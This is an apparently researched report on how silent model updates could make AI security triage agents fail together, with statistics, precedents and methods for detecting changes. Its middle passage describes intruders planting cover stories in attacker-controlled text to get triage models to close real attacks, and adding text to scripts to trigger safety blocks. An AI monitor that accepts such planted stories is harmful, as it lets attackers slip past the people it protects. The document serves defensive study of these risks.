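Even with verification, the provider decides who has access. OpenAI recently found a technical error in its checks and removed Daybreak Blue access from the individual accounts affected. It apologised and told the users to apply again, with no guarantee of regaining access.

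## How could one change make many security agents fail together?

Security agents at different organisations can fail on the same day (a correlated failure) if they share a model, a prompt or a safeguard and receive similar alerts. Alerts can be very repetitive. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded network activity that included a staged attack. One detection rule, which fires on every successful mail server login, produced 433 of them. If a model update changed how an agent interprets this harmless event, about a third of its verdicts could change, and the same could happen at every other customer that uses the rule.

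### Four routes from a change to a failure

A change can make an agent classify more harmless activity as malicious. In one of Tsegai and colleagues' cases, GPT-4.1 classified seven successful logins to one account within three minutes as an attack, with 95% confidence. The evidence was consistent with a mail program reconnecting. If a change made a model slightly more likely to flag rapid logins, it would make this mistake wherever people use such programs, and agents with permission to lock accounts would lock those people out.

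Changed instructions can have the same effect. When Tsegai and colleagues had GPT-4.1 review and revise its own verdicts, false alarms among the 1,022 harmless alerts rose from 8 to 65. A change of model can also have this effect. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) gave 35 alerts to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each recognised four of the five attacks, but Claude also flagged 3 of the 30 harmless alerts, while GPT-5 flagged none. Three alerts are too few to estimate a rate, but a vendor that compared only the number of attacks found would have missed the difference.

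A change can also make an agent dismiss more attacks, sometimes because its searches fail rather than because its judgement is poor. Tsegai and colleagues organised GPT-4.1's investigations in five ways, from a single pass with a few searches to a majority vote among three separate investigations. All five missed at least 40.4% of the 225 attack alerts. In one method, ReAct, the agent uses each search result to decide what to do next. It dismissed 30.3% of attacks when at least one search returned log records and 98.6% when none did. An empty result shows only that one search found nothing, but the agents often closed the alert because of it.

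A new model version that wrote slightly narrower searches could therefore dismiss more attacks, even if it weighed evidence as well as before. The customer's usual statistics would hardly change, because empty searches shifted the dismissal rate for harmless alerts by at most 2.8 percentage points.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports the same imbalance in a simulation of a large company's network. Language models closed about 90% of the false alarms that earlier software had raised, cutting them from 32.7 a day to about 3. But Gemini 4 also removed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that the earlier software had detected, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so for 17. A manager who looked only at false alarms would not have noticed that these alerts were gone.

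Intruders can exploit this shared weakness. Canale had another model write cover stories in places that an intruder controls, such as the command line of a malicious program, and rewrite them after each failed attempt. One story described a debugger as authorised for an urgent repair. Within eight attempts, such stories led Flash-Lite to close 56% of the attacks that it had not closed without one. An intruder who found a story that worked at one customer could reuse it at others with the same model. An update that made the model more likely to accept such stories would expose all of these customers at once.

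Refusals are a third way many agents could fail together. A stricter safeguard classifier can stop an investigation, as Hugging Face found when it tried to analyse an intrusion into its own systems. If intruders use one script against hundreds of organisations in the same week, agents at all of them may send that script to the same classifier. If the classifier blocks it, the agents stop working on the alerts that those organisations most need to understand. An intruder who noticed this could add text to the script to trigger the block.

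Finally, the model can give a sound answer that the vendor's software misreads. Two researchers found similar faults in their own experiments. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had models look for errors planted in code and documents. An audit later revealed that Song's software had recorded 14 failed or unreadable replies as reviews that found no errors. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) at first used a program that extracted a letter from each reply as the model's answer. The program misjudged one wordy model's accuracy by 26 percentage points, and the models' accuracy by 5 points on average. A vendor's software could make the same error if it is written to read a one-word verdict and an update makes the model's replies longer.

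A model update can also break tool calls. If the new version writes dates in a format that the vendor's search tool rejects, and the software reports the failed search as an empty result, the agent is likely to close the alert. Tsegai and colleagues avoided this confusion by recording failed searches separately from empty ones.

These failures would differ in how widely they spread. A stricter classifier can affect every vendor that uses the provider. Misread output would probably affect only one vendor, but nearly all of its customers, because they run the same software. The effects of a shift in judgement would be less uniform, because they depend on each vendor's prompt and each customer's alerts.

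### When the checking agent uses the same model

A vendor can have a second agent check the first one's verdicts. But if both run on the same model, an update that makes the first agent misread an alert may also make the second accept the misreading.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured a tendency of this kind in six small models that answered questions about medical images. Each model then judged in a fresh conversation whether its answers were correct, and on average accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. All six were more likely to accept their own mistakes than those of other models, even though they did not know which model had written an answer. The odds were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, after adjustment for each model's general leniency. Hiding the original answer helped little, since a model that solved a question again from scratch repeated its mistake or made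 a compatible one 79.0% of the time. Medical images are very different from login records, so the percentages may not carry over to a SOC.

Asking a model to reconsider its verdicts within the same conversation can introduce more errors than it fixes. In Tsegai and colleagues' tests, one such method corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 right ones to wrong, while another corrected 25 and changed 132 to wrong.

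Their own system, AIDA, got much better results, although it used GPT-4.1 throughout. One agent investigates and commits to a verdict, a second challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a judge decides. The judge overturned 31 verdicts and was right each time. AIDA missed only 3.1% of the attacks, so a checker can still be useful when it shares a model with the agent it checks.

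All 31 corrections were of false alarms, though, and the judge never overturned the investigating agent's dismissal of a real attack. In a second test scenario, the investigating agent searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs and found nothing except the original alert. The other two agents accepted this thin evidence, and AIDA missed the attack.

AIDA's performance also varied greatly with the model. Tsegai and colleagues measured it with the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were real and has a maximum of 1. With the same rules, AIDA scored 0.952 on Qwen3.5 9B and 0.098 on Llama 3.1 8B. Few updates would make that much difference, but when an agent shares a model with the challenger and judge that check it, any update to that model changes all three.

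Song's results give some support to using a different model as the checker. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the planted errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by another developer's model raised this to 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by the other developer's model, so that model may simply have been the better reviewer.

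### A worked example with 1,000 customers

Suppose 1,000 customers use an agent that can isolate a computer from the network without approval. Each customer receives 200 alerts a day, and the agent has a 0.1% chance of wrongly isolating a computer on each alert. Across all 200,000 alerts, the average is 200 wrong isolations a day. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is √(200,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 14, so the daily total is nearly always between 160 and 240.

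Suppose there is also a 1% chance each day of a shared change that raises every customer's error rate to 2%. A day with such a change would cause about 4,000 wrong isolations, and the average over all days would rise to 0.99 × 200 + 0.01 × 4,000 = 238.

The standard deviation rises far more, to about 378. Ordinary scatter contributes about 237 to the variance (the square of the standard deviation), and the gap of 3,800 between ordinary and bad days contributes 0.99 × 0.01 × 3,800², or about 143,000.

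Almost all of this spread comes from customers sharing the same change. If each customer had a separate 1% chance of an equally bad change, the average would still be 238, but the standard deviation would be only about 19. On a day with a shared change, about 982 of the 1,000 customers have at least one wrong isolation, compared with about 181 on an ordinary day.

On a bad day, a single customer has about four computers wrongly isolated, whether or not other customers have the same problem. The correlation matters most to people who serve many customers, such as the vendor's support staff, who would hear from almost all of them at once.

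The rates are invented to show how the arithmetic works. The example assumes that errors are independent once the day's error rate is set, that a bad change affects all customers equally, and that the vendor fixes it within a day. The results depend heavily on how long a bad change lasts. If each one lasted four days, about as long as OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, the average would be about 350 and the standard deviation about 740.

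The next table shows how approval rules, prompts and models alter the result.

| Arrangement | Ordinary day | Bad day | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model, no approval | 200 | 4,000 | 238 | 378 |
| Analysts reject 90% of wrong isolations | 20 | 400 | 24 | 38 |
| One isolation per customer per day without approval | 181 | 982 | 189 | 81 |
| Two prompts, one of them unaffected by the change | 200 | 2,100 | 219 | 190 |
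| Four models that change independently | 200 | 1,150 | 238 | 190 |

#### Approval rules

Analysts would cut the damage by 90% if they rejected wrong isolations as reliably on bad days as on ordinary ones. That assumption may be optimistic, because analysts often judge a proposal by the explanation that the changed model wrote. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, that when an AI system told analysts that activity was safe, they missed three times as many attacks as analysts working without it. If wrong isolation proposals influenced analysts similarly, and they rejected only half of them on a bad day, 2,000 would get through.

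A daily limit does not depend on anyone's judgement. Allowing one isolation per customer per day without approval would prevent three-quarters of the wrong isolations on a bad day but few on an ordinary one. The table assumes that analysts refuse every wrong isolation beyond the limit and that correct isolations do not count towards it. However, a customer with a real intrusion on five computers would have to wait for approval after the first isolation.

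Canale tested a fixed rule against the opposite error, closing real attacks. The rule sent the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts and let the model close others only if it was very confident. Of 127 detected attacks, 102 reached analysts whatever the model decided, and the other 25 depended on the model. Gemini 4 closed none of those 25, while a small model trained for the task closed 15. A bad update could therefore have caused analysts to miss at most 25 attacks in this set-up. In three further simulations, Gemini 4 closed four attacks, so the first result was partly luck.

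#### Different prompts

The two-prompt row shows the case where half the customers use a product whose prompt happens to protect it from the change. That is plausible, since Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5 Mini made far fewer newly wrong judgements with a longer prompt.

Different instructions can make agents that share a model miss different attacks, but some of their misses still overlap. Tsegai and colleagues' five methods share a model but use different instructions. The best one caught only 134 of the 225 attacks, while together they caught 199. All five missed the other 26, compared with about nine if their misses had been independent. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) also found that the way developers adapt a shared model significantly affects how similar its outcomes are across decision-makers, although the results were mixed.

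### Do different models make different mistakes?

With four models, bad days are almost four times as common, but each affects only a quarter of the customers. The table's assumption of independence is reasonable for bad changes, since updates from separate companies probably arrive independently, but it is less reasonable for mistakes the models already share.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another set, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models that shared a developer or an architecture agreed more often.

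More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for vendors, who want to combine the best models. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

Kim and colleagues' measure does not transfer directly to triage, because if the only verdicts are "malicious" and "harmless", two agents that are both wrong must give the same wrong verdict. A SOC instead needs to know how often different models are wrong about the same alert.

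Chen measured a similar kind of shared failure in 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, which is about 2.5 times the rate expected from the correlations between pairs of models. No vote among them could have produced a right answer to those 17. Because the test had only 330 problems, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%.

Correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time and the errors of any two are independent. All three might never be wrong together, or they might be wrong together a quarter of the time, depending on how the third model's errors relate to those of the other two.

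Mixing models still helps somewhat. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), models read a transcript and interpreted a teammate's behaviour. In one test, copies of one Claude model all misread the teammate in 9.0% of cases, compared with 7.5% for four different Claude models, even though the mixed group was less accurate individually. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research on AI-written software in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as expected if their failures were independent. It advises measuring how correlated the models' failures are, instead of relying on vendors' names, and doing so again after every model update. An organisation that chose two models because they failed on different alerts could lose that advantage when either one changed.

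#### Many decision-makers and one algorithm

Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, and much of their work on it concerns hiring. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. When 20 employers ranked applicants with randomly chosen language models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the employers had picked applicants independently at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable for all of the jobs, so errors may not explain the whole difference. The equivalent in security would be an intruder whose methods get past one customer's agent and so have a good chance of getting past the others.

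Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions, even if that algorithm is the most accurate choice for each user and nothing unexpected happens. That result applies poorly to SOCs because it concerns decision-makers who evaluate the same options, while each SOC handles its own alerts. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single shock can devastate a uniform crop, and a bad update is closer to that danger.

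Using several models can cause more errors overall if the alternatives are worse. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) defends the use of several algorithms on informational grounds, but only if the single algorithm is no better than each of the others. Suppose three of the four models in the table wrongly isolated computers on 0.3% of alerts instead of 0.1%. Wrong isolations on the worst days would still fall from 4,000 to about 1,400, but on an ordinary day they would rise from 200 to 500. Over a year, customers would have more than twice as many wrong isolations as with the one good model, even counting its occasional bad days.

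Charlotte AI uses several models within a single product, which limits the effect of a change to any one of them, but only if each model is good enough at its own task.

### How a model change would differ from the CrowdStrike update

The CrowdStrike update of July 19, 2024 is the best-known case of one change disabling security software at many organisations. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released new detection data at 04:09 UTC, and a bug in its validation software let a faulty entry through. Windows computers that received the update crashed. Customers could choose to run an older version of CrowdStrike's main software, but that choice did not apply to detection data, which CrowdStrike did not release in stages.

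Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices, as TechTarget reported. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty data after 78 minutes, but that did not fix computers that had already crashed, many of which had to be repaired in person. By July 29, ten days after the update, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were online again, according to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

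A bad model change would probably affect only some verdicts, and the agents would keep running. It would take longer to notice than a crashed computer, which is obvious within minutes, because a wrong verdict looks much like a right one. The provider could fix the problem centrally by restoring the old version, which every agent would use for its next alert, and nobody would need to visit the customer's computers. Staff would still have to reconnect machines that the agents had wrongly isolated and find alerts they had wrongly closed.

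Bassill, writing a few months after the outage to promote a rival security product, argued that a bad AI update would affect at least as many customers as the outage did. Bassill reasoned that wrong interpretations are harder to spot than broken detection, and that customers usually cannot ask for the previous model. Both points are sound, but they concern how long a failure lasts, and they do not show that a changed model would stop as much work as millions of computers that could not start.

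### Microsoft's email filters

Email filters are closer precedents because a central provider changes them for many organisations, and they fail by misjudging emails rather than crashing. Microsoft had two such failures in April 2025. From April 22 to 24, a machine-learning model in Exchange Online, its business email service, flagged legitimate Adobe emails as spam. Microsoft believed the model did so because the emails resembled real spam, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*.

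On April 25, the day after that problem ended, Exchange Online began treating messages from Gmail accounts as spam. BornCity's *Exchange Online* reports that Microsoft announced on May 1 that it had fixed the fault by returning to the previous version of a machine-learning model. The fault, which lasted about six days, is the nearest match to a silent model change because a new version misclassified a whole class of harmless messages.

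In September 2025, Microsoft's anti-spam service wrongly flagged safe links in emails and in Teams, its chat program. Cyber Security News reported that administrators then received false alerts that a user had clicked on a potentially malicious link. Those alerts could easily have reached a triage agent's queue. An agent that trusted the anti-spam service would have repeated its mistake, even with no change to the agent's own model.

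A similar failure in February 2026 lasted more than seven days. Microsoft's service notice *EX1227432* (2026) attributes it to an updated rule for identifying malicious links. Microsoft had tightened the rule to catch more sophisticated phishing, but it also quarantined legitimate email. The notice does not mention a learned model, but customers would have seen much the same result if one had caused the failure.

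These cases show that one central change can cause the same wrong judgement in many organisations, and that the provider may take days to correct it even when it can restore an earlier version. They do not establish how many customers a typical failure affects, since Microsoft's 2026 notice gives the scope only as "some users". All four cases are false positives. People notice and complain when expected emails go missing, but if an update let more phishing emails through, few recipients would know that the old version would have stopped them.

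### Why no similar case is known for language models

A limited search of news reports found no case of a language-model agent giving wrong responses across many customers after an update. That is weak evidence that none has occurred, because such a failure could easily go unreported.

Individual customers may not notice a moderate failure. If a change doubled the error rate in the worked example from 0.1% to 0.2%, a customer would go from one wrong isolation every five days to two, which could easily be chance. The vendor would see the daily total across all customers rise from 200 to 400, or 14 standard deviations above normal. The vendor is therefore best placed to notice the pattern, but publishing it would embarrass the vendor.

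Attacks that an agent dismisses are even less likely to become public. A customer might discover the intrusion weeks later and focus on finding out what the intruder took. If it traced the failure to a closed alert, it would need a record of the model version to connect that alert to an update. It would also have to hear from other victims to learn that the failure was widespread, and companies rarely tell each other about intrusions.

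US guidance also doesn't require anyone to report such a failure. In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten practices for handling incidents with AI agents, including how to report them. All ten are voluntary, according to Townsend (2026) in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

It is also possible that no large failure has happened yet. Agents that can contain threats without approval, such as Blackpoint Cyber's, are still new, and an agent that only advises is unlikely to cause an outage that makes the news.

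## Can customers detect a change nobody announced?

A customer can look for a silent change by sending a model the same inputs at two times and comparing the answers. Answers also vary from run to run, so the customer has to show that the two sets of answers differ by more than this ordinary variation. Some variation remains even at temperature zero, because providers process many customers' requests together and the size of each batch slightly alters the arithmetic.

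Several methods test for a change by shuffling answers. The tester measures the distance between the old answers and the new ones, then pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and measures the distance between the groups. The tester repeats the random split many times to learn how large a distance chance tends to produce. If fewer than 5% of the splits give a distance at least as large as the original one, the tester concludes that the model's behaviour has changed.

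At that threshold, an unchanged model causes a false alarm in about one test out of 20. Hourly testing would produce about 440 false alarms a year, so continuous monitoring needs a stricter rule.

### Tests that use the model's probabilities

The most demanding tests need a trusted copy of the model. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that takes one answer from the provider and about 100 from the tester's own copy, then checks how highly the copy ranks the provider's choice of words. A vendor could run this test on an open-weight model but not on GPT or Claude, whose weights are secret.

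Log-probability tracking is a less demanding method. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token before picking one. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply and records these values. The test does this ten times, averages the values for each token and repeats the whole procedure later. The test statistic is the average gap between the old and new averages. A token whose average log probability moved from −1.2 to −1.5 would contribute 0.3.

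An unrelated letter works as a probe because retraining usually changes all of a model's weights at least slightly. Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 290 modified versions of five small open-weight models, some with only one step of extra training. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Their method reached 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test of 100 algebra questions. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions.

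The main drawback is that many providers don't return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues got them from only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models. (An endpoint is an address at which one provider serves one model.) Providers can also make the method more expensive by setting a minimum output length. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

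### Hourly checks of 189 endpoints

Because the checks were cheap, Chauvin and colleagues could monitor 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each endpoint's latest 24 readings with the 24 before them. To limit false alarms, they reported a change only if the gap was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average.

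Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers. This averages about one per endpoint for every 14 months of monitoring. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, although a provider could easily keep such a model fixed. They found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but found one in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure, the cloud service that also supplies Security Copilot's models.

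xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply when asked about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

The results cannot be checked against actual changes without the providers' records. Because the threshold was strict, most of the 37 alarms probably reflect real shifts in output, but nobody outside the companies can say what caused them. The number of missed changes is also unknown. For example, if a provider moved its traffic to a new version over several weeks, the difference from one day to the next might never have been large enough to trigger an alarm.

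### Tests that use only the text

Model Equality Testing works with any model that returns text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, give the model 25 snippets of Wikipedia to continue and collect about ten continuations of each. They compare continuations of the same snippet position by position and count how often they match. The test statistic is:

average matches within the old sample + average matches within the new sample − 2 × average matches between the two samples

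The result is near zero if both samples come from the same model. It rises if the continuations in each sample resemble one another more than they resemble those in the other sample.

With this many continuations, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected a real change about three times out of four. The changes included quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1.

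The test did much worse on Chauvin and colleagues' 290 modified models, with an AUC of 0.670. Many of those modifications were far smaller than quantisation, so the two results are compatible. In that evaluation, hourly checks cost $146 a year.

Customers can also measure the style of the text. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) score each text on features such as word count, sentiment and variety of vocabulary. They then compare two samples of text on each feature using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the samples' cumulative distributions. For example, if 40% of the old explanations and 65% of the new ones were under 100 words, the gap at 100 words would be 25 percentage points.

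This method needs a lot of text to find small changes. Dima and colleagues mixed the output of two OpenAI models and tested whether they could detect a shift in the proportions. With 11,000 texts in each sample, they detected a shift of three percentage points from word count 97% of the time, but never a two-point shift. With 22,000, they detected a two-point shift 84% of the time, but never a one-point shift.

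The method can also detect a hidden change to a system prompt. Dima and colleagues had Llama 3 write 3,000 book reviews with its normal instructions. They then added a line calling it the darkest and saddest model ever, told it to ignore that line, and had it write 3,000 more. Individual reviews looked normal, but average sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. A line calling the model the happiest ever also lowered sentiment, to 0.48. The test detected both changes, but because sentiment fell in both cases, the direction of the shift could not show what the added line said.

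Multiple-choice questions need far fewer answers. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. They ask five such questions 50 times each and compare the counts with 1,000 stored answers per question. A chi-squared test measures how far the counts for each question differ from those expected if the model had not changed. They then combine the five results with a formula that gives extra weight to strong evidence, so a clear difference on one question can still be detected when the other four show little.

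Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For each of the four whose costs they examined, an audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 and gave the right answer more than 99.5% of the time. That figure is an average over 16 cases. Another model had replaced the expected one in 15 of them, and nothing had changed in the other, so the test could still raise false alarms in 5% of audits of an unchanged model. The test also sometimes reacts to different settings or a different system prompt on the same model. This is a nuisance for someone who wants to prove that a reseller is cheating, but a security vendor would want to know about those changes too.

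The stored answers can also show how much traffic a fallback model is handling. Suppose the requested model picks the number 7 in 60% of its answers and the fallback model does so in 20%. If 7 now makes up 50% of the answers, the fallback model is probably answering a quarter of the requests. Miao and colleagues' method does this for all the questions at once and chooses the share that best explains the counts. It assumes that the provider redirects requests regardless of their content, as it might when its servers are overloaded. A safeguard that redirects only suspicious requests would not redirect a question about colours, so the estimate would be zero.

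*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that sends 800 short requests every few hours and turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content. It measures the distance between the latest answers and a baseline, then adds up the evidence from successive checks under a rule designed for continuous monitoring. In trials with hourly checks, it detected a new model version, different serving software and quantisation at the next check. It needed 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6.

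### Inputs on which the model is nearly undecided

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method intended to match the sensitivity of log probabilities using only text. It searches for "border inputs", for which two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice.

A low temperature makes a near-tie between two tokens sensitive to small changes. If the tokens' scores differ by *d*, the odds between them at temperature *T* are e^(*d*/*T*) to 1. Suppose an update moves two tied tokens apart by 0.05. At temperature 1, the odds become about 51 to 49, a change that would take thousands of answers to detect. At temperature 0.01, they become 148 to 1, and a model that used to alternate between two answers now almost always gives the same one.

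To find border inputs, B3IT sends very short inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. It then samples five of them 50 times each as a reference. A later check needs only three answers per input, or 15 in total. The test statistic is the total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the new distribution to match the old one.

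On modified versions of nine small open-weight models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at an estimated $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The next best text-only method, Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, reached 0.88 at $67 a year. From these results, B3IT's developers claim that it performs comparably to methods with more access, at one-thirtieth the cost of the next best black-box method. They ran the comparison themselves on models of up to 9 billion parameters, so the ratio could be different for the much larger models in security products. Log-probability tracking is still cheaper where a provider supports it.

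Chauvin and colleagues also checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. The provider Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes, a redirect of requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter model. Another entry in the changelog may explain two more.

A change counted as lasting only if it persisted for at least four days. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update was in use for about that long, so a vendor following the same rule might not have confirmed the change until OpenAI was withdrawing it. A vendor could use a shorter period, but it would get more false alarms.

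B3IT also requires a visible first token and a custom temperature, which newer models may not offer. It failed on two endpoints where hidden reasoning made the first token invisible. GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature, so a vendor could not run B3IT on it as designed.

### Harmless changes and missed ones

A statistically clear change may have no effect on security decisions. In December 2025, Stability Monitor raised an alarm about the provider Parasail, which told Leshin and colleagues that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. One of the 37 alarms from log-probability tracking probably came from a superficial change in how the provider converted tokens into text, since the probabilities themselves had not changed.

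Gao and colleagues found that their distance measure moderately predicted differences in accuracy on programming problems, accounting for about 39% of the variation (R² = 0.39). Some pairs of endpoints were far apart but almost equally accurate, often because both did badly and made different mistakes. An alarm from a general test therefore justifies running a security test but is weak grounds for switching off an agent.

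Missing a real change is the more dangerous error. General tests are good at detecting changes to a model's weights, since these tend to affect answers on every subject. Gao and colleagues could detect extra training on computer code from the way a model continued Wikipedia articles. But many of the changes that matter to a SOC don't alter the weights. The letter "x" is unlikely to trigger a stricter safeguard classifier, and a length limit may leave the first token unchanged. The Claude Code bug that deleted old reasoning affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, which a one-token test never creates.

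Customers are also likely to miss faults that affect few requests. In August 2025, Anthropic initially sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. A tester who sent one request an hour would have had about an 18% chance of hitting the fault at least once in a day, and one odd answer among 24 would barely have changed the average. Even with 22,000 texts, Dima and colleagues' method could not detect a shift of one percentage point.

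### Why buyers of a finished product can't run these tests

All of these methods assume that the tester can send the model any input. A customer of a finished security agent usually can't, because the vendor holds the account with the model provider and the vendor's software writes the prompts. The customer can't send a single letter 50 times or set the temperature.

Buying separate access to the same model would help a customer detect changes only a little. The customer may not know which model the vendor uses, and the same model can behave differently on another cloud service, as it did when Anthropic's faults mostly did not affect Amazon's customers. The customer's own requests would also bypass the vendor's system prompt, so they would not reveal a change to it.

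A customer can instead test the whole product with staged alerts. Staff might report harmless and malicious test emails, or run a password spray against a dummy account. This covers every layer between the alert and the verdict, including the vendor's software, but it is slow. A few hundred test emails would take up a noticeable part of a day's queue, and a careless test might cause an agent with authority to act to block a real sender or isolate a real computer. Corrections that analysts have stored in the agent can also change its verdicts, so the customer would have to rule those out before blaming the model.

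### A canary set of past alerts

For a vendor, or a customer that has built its own agent, the most relevant test is a canary set. This is a fixed collection of past alerts with known verdicts, which the agent judges again at regular intervals. The known verdicts should come from completed investigations by people, because a test based on the agent's own earlier verdicts would show only whether its verdicts had changed.

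The test set should include the kinds of cases where earlier changes did damage, such as harmless events that resemble attacks, investigations that pause for hours, and scripts that might trigger a safeguard. It also needs enough real attacks to score separately. If only 10% of reported emails are attacks, a random sample of 435 would contain about 44 attacks, too few to show a moderate rise in missed attacks.

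Replaying an old case is difficult with agents because they search for evidence as they work. The original logs may no longer exist, and a file that was unknown last year may now be on lists of known malware, which would make the case easier. The tester can save the results of the original searches and feed them back to the agent, but a new model version may run a search that has no saved result. If the tester tells the agent that this search found nothing, a wrong answer may reflect the missing data rather than a change in the model.

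The provider's monitoring could also flag a replay of hundreds of malicious scripts as an attack. Since OpenAI can suspend an organisation for suspicious traffic, a vendor would be wise to run the test under its own `safety_identifier` and spread it over several hours.

#### How many cases it takes

The number of test cases needed depends on the size of the change the tester wants to detect. Tests are usually designed to have a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the change. By that standard, if each period uses different cases, detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90% takes about 435 cases per period. Detecting a fall from 99% to 98% takes about 2,320, because the change is much smaller relative to the random variation in the results.

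Replaying identical cases reduces these numbers, because the test no longer has to allow for one period happening to contain harder alerts. The tester can compare the verdicts case by case. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of McNemar's test, which counts only the flips, meaning cases that one version got right and the other got wrong. If the model has not become worse, a flip is as likely to be an improvement as a deterioration. Nine or more flips for the worse out of ten would then happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so that result is good evidence of a decline. Eight out of ten would fall just short of the usual threshold.

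Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of cases such a comparison needs. If *b* is the share of cases that go from right to wrong and *c* the share that go from wrong to right, the formula amounts to:

*N* = 7.85 × [*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²] / (*b* − *c*)²

The constant 7.85 comes from the 5% and 80% standards. The table applies the formula to both falls in accuracy.

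| Fall in accuracy | Different cases in each period | Same cases, new version corrects half the old mistakes | Same cases, new version corrects none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 90% | 435 | 306 | 149 |
| 99% to 98% | 2,320 | 1,562 | 777 |

Replay saves the most cases when the two versions agree on most of them. Kotawala compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that replay reduced the number of cases needed by a median factor of 2.15. Successive versions of one model may agree more often than those pairs did, which would increase the saving.

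Kübler and colleagues recommend removing cases that are unlikely to flip, since these add cost but almost no information. They could cut one large benchmark nearly in half and still keep most of the cases that flipped. A SOC could likewise remove obvious spam, but the agent's accuracy on the remaining cases would then be lower than its accuracy in daily use. The SOC should still keep the severe attacks that the agent has always caught, even though they rarely flip.

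Two complications increase the amount of testing needed. An agent's verdicts vary from run to run, so some flips are noise, and the tester may need to run each case several times. Frequent testing also requires a stricter threshold. In Kotawala's leaderboard example, a rule that stays valid however often someone checks roughly doubled the threshold. By the same formula, doubling the threshold would require almost three times as many cases.

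#### Rare, severe errors

Even a large canary set can easily miss rare mistakes. Suppose a change makes an agent wrongly isolate a hospital's main server in one out of 1,000 alerts of a certain kind. A set of 435 such alerts would have a 65% chance of showing no errors. The tester would need about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the error already occurred in 0.1% of alerts and a change doubled the rate, the tester would need about 23,500 different cases in each period to detect the increase.

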